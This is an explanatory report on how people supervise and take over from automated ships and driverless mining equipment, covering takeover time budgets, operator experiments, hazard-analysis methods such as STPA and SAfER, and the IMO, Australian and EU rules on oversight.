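The minor effect of monitoring time may not carry over to real work, because half an hour is short compared with a working shift and participants in an experiment know that something is going to happen. Gamers did as well as navigators in short interventions, but this doesn't show that a gamer could run a ship, since a navigator's training also covers weather, traffic rules and machinery faults that may never have come up in the test. The two problems also came in a fixed order, so practice could partly explain any difference between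 responding to a handover and taking over unprompted.

### Other experiments with shore operators

*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes an earlier trial in which six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships through a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The researchers measured performance and had participants rate their own situation awareness. They concluded that human factors problems, including limits of human perception, could remain even when every technical component is reliable. One likely difficulty is that bridge equipment is designed for someone who can also look out of the window and feel the ship roll.

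Neither trial establishes how many ships one person can supervise. A student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, examined that question with 13 people in groups that monitored one, three or six vessels. With only four or five people in a group, one unusually good operator could change the result. Calculating fan-out would require data on how often real ships need help from an operator, and there are still few ships to collect it from.

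The time operators need to take over is slightly clearer. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover probably takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. If so, the shorter window in the NTNU experiment was close to the minimum, and poor results there reflect the limited time as much as the operators' performance.

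### Takeover as a time budget

An operator who takes over has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The ship then needs time to respond:

time needed = notice + understand + decide + act + ship's response

The takeover succeeds only if this total is shorter than the time until the ship reaches the hazard. In a made-up example, a ship moving at 5 metres a second, almost 10 knots, is heading towards an anchored boat 1,500 metres away and will reach it in 300 seconds. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice the alert, 60 to understand the situation, 20 to decide and 10 to enter a new course. The ship then takes another 120 seconds to turn clear. The total is 240 seconds, which leaves a minute to spare.

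Small changes use up that minute:

| Situation | Time to hazard | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored boat, operator free | 300 s | 240 s | 60 s |
| Anchored boat, operator busy with another ship for 90 s | 300 s | 330 s | −30 s |
| Oncoming ship at the same speed, operator free | 150 s | 240 s | −90 s |

In the last case the distance between the two ships shrinks by 10 metres a second, so the alert would have to come when they were at least 2,400 metres apart. An operator who noticed, understood, decided and acted in half the time would only reduce the total from 240 seconds to 180, because the ship accounts for half of the original time.

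Earlier detection is one remedy. Another, which *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends, is for the ship to act on its own to give the operator more time. If the ship in the example could halve its speed the moment it raised the alert, it would have 600 seconds before it reached the anchored boat. A real ship would gain less time, because it slows gradually and its rudder works less well at low speed. Slowing down can also confuse an approaching ship, since the collision regulations often require one of two ships to keep its course and speed so that the other can avoid it. The automation therefore has to choose a delaying action that suits the situation, which is itself a hard problem.

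### What ship's masters report

Conventional ships provide some evidence on how long takeover lasts. When a junior officer on watch meets a problem, he or she may call the master, who arrives on the bridge knowing little about what has happened. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treated this as a takeover from a system that had been running without the master, and surveyed 47 qualified masters about it.

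Respondents said that in their most recent emergency they needed 3.2 minutes on average to build situation awareness and take control, and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful emergency, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. The most stressful emergency therefore left an average of five minutes for the remaining steps, including the ship's response, which seems comfortable.

The average is a poor basis for designing a centre, which also has to work for the masters who said they needed as long as ten minutes in an emergency. Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a ship at 18 knots covers about 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The masters also gave their times from memory, and people rarely time themselves in an emergency. Experience made almost no difference to the times they reported.

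The three minutes include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would not have to make. But an operator taking over from automation would not get the officer's briefing and may need longer without it. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters called the officer's handover effective. Only 18 called the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 called the alarms ineffective.

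The survey also suggests that the events that need a person are hard to list in advance. Nobody mentioned fire when asked why they were usually called. Fire came up only when Wróbel and colleagues asked about the most stressful call.

### A vest that signals hazards

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) compared how people monitor two kinds of autonomous vehicle, a road vehicle and a drone. The study tested 18 postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University. They monitored one vehicle at a time, using four camera views, a vibrating vest, or both.

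About ten seconds into each trial, a sound signalled the hazard, and up to three other vehicles approached from roughly 50 metres away at 15 metres a second. The vest vibrated at a spot that showed where each one was coming from. Participants did not take control at any point; their task was to report, with no time limit, how many vehicles there had been, where they were and in what order they came.

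Situation awareness came from SART self-ratings, which combine three scores:

SART = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

| Vehicle | Cameras only | Vest only | Cameras and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The paper's text gives 23.7 for the road vehicle with cameras and vest, but its table gives 25.5, which matches the sum of the component scores. Across both vehicles, ratings were significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. Drones produced lower awareness and a higher workload than road vehicles. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays, but with 18 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

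Surprisingly, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views did. They may have known more, since the simulation gave the vest each hazard's exact location, while camera users had to find the hazards themselves. A fairer comparison would have marked the hazards on the screens as well. Alternatively, the vest users may only have felt surer, because SART mainly reflects confidence. Participants' reports of the hazards could have shown which explanation was right, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the questionnaires.

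Little of this carries over to ships. A cue that works without looking is valuable when a hazard arrives in about three seconds, as in the experiment, but a shore operator often has minutes, which is enough time to read a chart. The operator also needs to know what the other ship will do next more than which side it is on. Other vessels approach on a flat surface, which resembles the road vehicle's situation more than the drone's, and the vest seemed to add less with the road vehicle. An operator supervising three ships would first have to work out which one the vibration referred to. The vest could still help draw the operator's attention to an alert while they are looking at another screen. The study does not show that the vest would speed up a takeover, because participants never had to take control.

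### What the IMO code expects

IMO's committees began reviewing how their rules apply to autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The code that followed is voluntary, and IMO invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships under the main international safety convention, SOLAS, so it would not apply to the Stockholm ferry.

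Every ship should have exactly one human master at a time. The master may work from a remote operations centre only when nobody is on board; otherwise, the master should be on board too. A company that keeps a few engineers aboard to look after the machinery therefore cannot move the master ashore, but remote operators can still do some of the work.

Remote operators should at least meet the qualification requirements of the international convention on seafarers' training, and have extra training in remote operation. The gamers in the NTNU experiment would not qualify, however well they performed. Each centre should have a separate certificate for every ship it operates.

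The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre with several ships should have a staffing document for each and a plan for sharing out the watches, which every flag state involved has to approve. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean repeating part of the risk assessment. Dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control an affected ship until the emergency is over. A centre that gives one person three ships therefore needs someone else who can take over the other two at short notice.

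Several provisions address problems that have occurred in mines and refineries. It should never be possible to control a ship from two places at once, and the ship and the centre should both show clearly which place has control. If practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, which would have removed many of the repeated alerts at Toledo. Operators should help test the system in realistic conditions before it is certified.

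The code is much vaguer about takeover. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness, which the code defines by the same three levels as Endsley. It gives no specific time, and a single figure would make little sense for both a harbour and an ocean. But a flag state could ask for a time budget for each stage of the voyage, based on times measured with the centre's own operators. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could check that the time is ample. Under the code, the means of overriding the automation should also let the operator take control immediately, which is sensible, but an operator can have control long before understanding the situation well enough to use it.

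Another provision says operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over. The experiments on vigilance and complacency suggest that nobody can meet that standard for a whole shift watching ships that almost never need help. The code says watch duties should be designed to keep people attentive, but it doesn't say how.

IMO plans to learn from experience before making the rules binding. It aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 that would take effect in 2032, but according to IMO's report, several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee ran out of time to design the trial period in May and left that to its December 2026 session. It also postponed a Saudi proposal for the code to cover interaction between people and automation. UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* points out that the code makes the master responsible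 for operating the ship safely but does not settle who is legally liable when control is split between people and software.

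## Methods and rules for designing the operator's role

Under the ship code, operators should help test a system before it is certified. By then, designers have usually decided what the screens show, when the automation hands back control and roughly how many machines one person will supervise. Researchers who study mining automation want mines to deal with these questions before they buy a system.

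### Human systems integration

Human systems integration is an engineering process for designing staffing, training, interfaces, safety and health together with the technology. It began in defence, and the US Department of Defense and NASA both require a plan for it when they acquire new systems. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues adapted US railway industry guidance for use in mines and divided the work into six domains.

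| Domain | What it covers | A question about driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | How many people are needed, and in which roles | Who runs the trucks while a controller takes a break? |
| Personnel | Who is suited to each role | Does a controller need experience in the pit? |
| Training | What people must learn, and how to check that they still know it | Do people know what a truck in exception mode may do next? |
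| Human factors engineering | How well displays, controls and tasks suit people | Can a driver see a truck's permission line at any map scale? |
| Safety | How people could get hurt, and how design can prevent it | Can removing a vehicle from the system set a truck moving? |
| Health | How the work affects the people who do it | Do high monitors strain controllers' necks? |

A decision in one domain affects the others. For example, giving each controller more trucks saves on staffing but may require better displays and longer training.

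Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect automation to increase the need for training. Controllers need to understand the system's logic and what can happen when they override it, and to practise emergency procedures often. Varying the practice tasks and giving less frequent feedback can make trainees perform worse during the course but remember more afterwards, so a mine that judges courses by performance on the last day may choose the wrong one.

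### From purchase to operation

The process starts with an analysis of what people will do and under which conditions, what mistakes they could make, and how they would notice them. At Northparkes, representatives of everyone with a stake in the new loaders spent three days working out what would change across the mine. The group realised, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, that automation would affect every underground task, partly because people could no longer pass through areas where the loaders were running.

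The analysis leads to requirements that designers have to meet. Suppose it shows that controllers can't tell when a road is slippery. The mine might require that a controller learn within a minute that a ramp has been watered. Designers could add a button to the water cart or make it send a signal whenever it sprays. They would then have controllers try an early version in a simulator while also dealing with telephone calls and breakdowns, and measure their workload and situation awareness. If the controllers missed the signal, the designers would change it and test it again.

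Before the system goes into service, a final test checks every requirement. Manuals should describe the work as people actually do it, which may differ from how managers imagine it.

The design process continues during operation because the software keeps changing. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines put considerable effort into testing updates, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. An update can also make earlier training out of date.

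They want mines to require a human systems integration plan from any company that offers them new technology. The vendor would describe:

- the system, the people who will work with it and experience with earlier versions
- the qualifications of its own specialists
- how it will identify and deal with risks to people
- the work planned in each of the six domains, and who will do it
- a schedule linked to the project's main decisions.

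Such a plan would let a mine compare vendors before paying, but a mine without human factors specialists may struggle to tell whether a well-written plan is actually good. The vendor also doesn't control the mine's rosters or staffing. Making part of the payment depend on tests with the mine's own operators would probably give the vendor a stronger incentive than the plan alone.

### Hazards without a broken part

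Engineers often look for hazards with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). They list the components, ask how each could fail and assess the consequences. This method suits a brake or a pump, but it can miss hazards that arise when every component works. In December 2019, for example, two trucks correctly resumed their last command while operators were boarding them.

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues give another example in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. An excavator driver marks a loading bay on a screen, and a driverless truck drives into the bay. The system takes account of the excavator's body but not its arm and bucket. If the excavator moves after the driver has marked the bay, the bucket may be in the truck's way. The two machines can then collide even though the driver's command was correct when given and the truck follows it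 exactly.

The group that analysed this task with FMECA considered only a missing bay or a bay in the wrong place. It found the problem with the bucket later that day, when it used a method that looks at the timing of commands.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

That method was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which situations could lead to them.
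2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, showing commands and feedback.
3. Ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, out of order or given for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why that might happen, and change the design.

In the workshop on haul trucks, the group applied this to someone who has to pause or suspend a truck before approaching it. The loss to prevent is a death, and the hazard is a truck moving while someone is close to it.

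| Problem with the command | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing | The person presses the button but nothing happens |
| Wrong | The person selects the wrong truck, or releases a paused one |
| Too early | The truck stops too close to other vehicles or an intersection |
| Too late | The truck hits another machine or a windrow |
| Out of order | The person approaches a faulted truck without suspending it, after talking to the controller and checking the mode lights |

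The group gave high priority to the danger that someone would think a truck was safe when it wasn't. Possible causes included pressing the wrong button and misunderstanding the mode lights. The group left the remedies column blank for this danger.

### Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience

Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) starts with how people make decisions. The group first lists the signs that show whether a situation is safe and asks how design could make them easier to perceive, understand and project into the future. Perception, understanding and projection are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

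For someone approaching a truck, one such sign is the boundary of the area the trucks have been locked out of. This boundary appears on the screen in the vehicle but not on the ground, so a person on foot can leave the protected area without noticing. The group suggested marking the boundary with a laser or warning the person with a beeper.

The group then considers seven ways in which people might act:

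- avoiding or forgetting the task
- acting out of habit
- guessing
- copying others or what worked before
- responding to cues
- following the procedure
- reasoning it through.

For each one, it covers what someone might plausibly do, what would follow and whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate that action. For example, someone might forget to carry an active portable stop device and then be unable to stop the trucks. The group wanted to prevent this with a boom gate that opens only if the device is active.

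SAfER can also identify useful habits, which a method designed only to find errors would probably miss. For example, drivers of light vehicles had learned to take corners in a way that kept them clear of the trucks' permission lines, which avoided unnecessary stops. The group wanted the design to promote this.

### Comparing four methods

Hassall and colleagues at the University of Queensland compared FMECA, STPA and SAfER with HAZID (hazard identification), a simpler traditional method in which a group describes unwanted events, their causes and consequences, and rates the risk. Maules Creek Coal had to provide the study under a legally enforceable undertaking relating to an incident in April 2018, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *New report explores automation risk in mining*.

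The researchers held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haulage, automated longwall mining and a remotely operated coal processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each workshop and spent 75 minutes on each method, always in the order HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA. By the time they reached STPA, they had already discussed the same hazards three times and were probably tired.

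The methods found much the same things. At the longwall workshop, all four identified the danger that a surface operator would move the wrong roof support and crush someone underground. HAZID also found that, even with no broken parts, driverless trucks at the processing plant could tip ore into a bin without the plant's permission while people were working underneath.

Traditional methods can therefore find such hazards if a participant thinks of them. The haulage group also used HAZID to identify the hazard of a truck moving off as someone approached, but participants may have known about the December 2019 near miss, which had happened 17 months earlier. Several participants said that HAZID depends on experience, which is scarce when a technology is new.

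The groups ran out of time, which makes it harder to tell what each method missed. In the haulage workshop, the SAfER analysis covered only four of the seven ways of acting, and the FMECA analysis didn't reach the emergency stop. Hassall and colleagues give no costs for the methods. Participants expected a thorough STPA to take a lot of time and pointed out that it requires people who know the control system.

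After the longwall and processing plant workshops, seven to nine people rated each method from 1 to 5. The team did not collect ratings after the haulage workshop.

| Average rating | HAZID | FMECA | SAfER | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 3.78 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Finds threats | 4.00 | 3.71 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Assesses size of impact | 3.89 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Helps choose actions | 3.44 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 3.88 |

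(The report's abstract wrongly gives HAZID the top rating for finding threats and SAfER the top rating for assessing impact.)

SAfER scored highest overall, but the differences are too small to show which method is best. If one of the eight people changed a rating by two points, the average would move by 0.25, which is the whole gap between SAfER and HAZID on finding threats. Maureen Hassall, who led the comparison, also helped develop SAfER, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

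The researchers also measured how far participants agreed, using the Shannon entropy ratio:

SER = −(sum over the five ratings of [P × ln P]) ÷ ln 5

P is the share of people who chose each rating. The ratio is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across all the ratings. STPA scored 0.23 on finding threats, which corresponds to seven people giving it 4 and one giving it 5. But the measure ignores how far apart the ratings are. A group split evenly between 1 and 5 gets 0.43, the same as a group split evenly between 4 and 5, although the first group disagrees far more.

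The comments are more useful than the scores. Participants found HAZID familiar but subjective, and thought FMECA was better suited to equipment failures. Some regarded SAfER as a design tool that should accompany a risk assessment. They liked drawing the STPA diagram because it helped the group agree on how the system worked.

Hassall and colleagues suggest combining the methods. A group would start with the diagram, then use HAZID for an existing system or a mix of STPA and FMECA for a new one, and finally apply a refined version of SAfER. They haven't tested this combination, but it makes sense to rely on people's experience with an existing system and to use a more systematic method for a new one.

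### Rules in Australia

Australia has no single national regulator for driverless mining equipment. Burns (2022) explains in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* that most states have adopted similar work safety laws but enforce them separately, and that the federal government has no overriding powers.

Western Australia introduced the first code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015. The state's mines department spent 18 months developing it with a working group of local industry experts, according to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*. Under the code, mines should consider, among other things, how people approach failed equipment and how they confirm a change of mode.

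The code is guidance, and a mine can use another method that protects people at least as well. It still has some legal weight, because an inspector may refer to it when ordering a mine to fix a problem or stop work (WorkSafe WA, 2025). The code's official page, which the state updated in February 2025, still refers to the 1994 mine safety act, although new legislation replaced that act in 2022.

According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum, one of the code's aims is to help mines show that a system is "safe and performing as designed". In December 2019 the trucks restarted as designed, so showing that they performed as designed would not have helped.

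New South Wales followed with a guideline in September 2020. Phillips, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *NSW worker-protection guideline*, say it is meant to help mines manage the risks of the technology. Like the Western Australian code, the guideline lets mines choose the method.

The international standard ISO 17757 (2017, with a 2019 edition) covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues start from the risks it identifies when they address safety, one of their six domains.

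Rules on mine traffic also affect people who drive among the trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026, covers the design and maintenance of haul roads, and the selection and operation of mobile equipment.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and puts the main duties on manufacturers. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. This function must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention, including ones that are about to happen. The machine must not operate if the function is inactive.

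At Wilpinjong, the operator had small camera views from the dozer that hit the excavator, but was busy with another dozer, and no alert drew attention to those views. A requirement to alert the supervisor addresses that problem more directly than extra camera views would. But the regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person supervises, and a complete view of one machine doesn't guarantee that someone can keep track of several.

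The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used to operate water, gas and electricity supplies. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act, the people overseeing such systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and intervene or override it when necessary.

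These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

In their work on AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that rules on oversight specify what people must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. This criticism also applies to industrial plants and to the ship code's requirement that operators always be prepared to take over. Designers and employers have to make it possible for people to stay attentive, for instance by assigning fewer machines per person and scheduling regular breaks.

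### Whether the mining documents say enough about people

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that the Western Australian code, the New South Wales guideline, ISO 17757 and a guideline from the Global Mining Guidelines Group all put too little emphasis on integrating people and technology. They contrast these documents with the US defence approach, in which safety is one part of human systems integration.

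The criticism is fair about design but too sweeping if it means that the documents ignore people. The Western Australian code, for example, covers people approaching failed equipment. It lacked a process for finding out whether those people could tell which trucks were safe to board.

More detailed rules would not necessarily fix this. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that detailed design standards are often too general for a particular situation, don't resolve trade-offs and reflect the technology of their time. Requiring a process avoids some of these problems but is harder to enforce. An inspector can check whether a dozer stops 20 metres from an excavator, but can't easily judge whether a company analysed its operators' tasks well.

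The New South Wales regulator has moved slightly towards the critics' position. NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025), on collisions involving autonomous equipment, lists the University of Queensland study as relevant guidance. This points mines to STPA and SAfER but doesn't require them to use either. The fact sheet also names controls, including collision avoidance and effective isolation.

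### Evidence that the process works

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues write that effective human systems integration is understood to improve safety, shorten training and raise productivity, but they give no measurements to support this. STPA has helped develop automated haulage and dozers, including mission planning for the type of dozer used at Wilpinjong, but they don't report whether it reduced accidents.

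Northparkes is the most detailed mining example of involving operators in design. Its operators' suggestions led to display changes that reduced equipment damage, which is good evidence that involving operators can reveal problems designers have missed. The study doesn't show how much the whole process improved results, because it had no comparison mine and the rise in output came from running the loaders for more of the day.

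Different mines often buy the same system, so a better test is feasible. Researchers could compare mines that involved operators before the purchase with mines that brought them in only for training, and count the incidents, overrides and design changes in the first two years. They would have to allow for differences in management, since a company that consults its operators early is probably also well managed in other ways.
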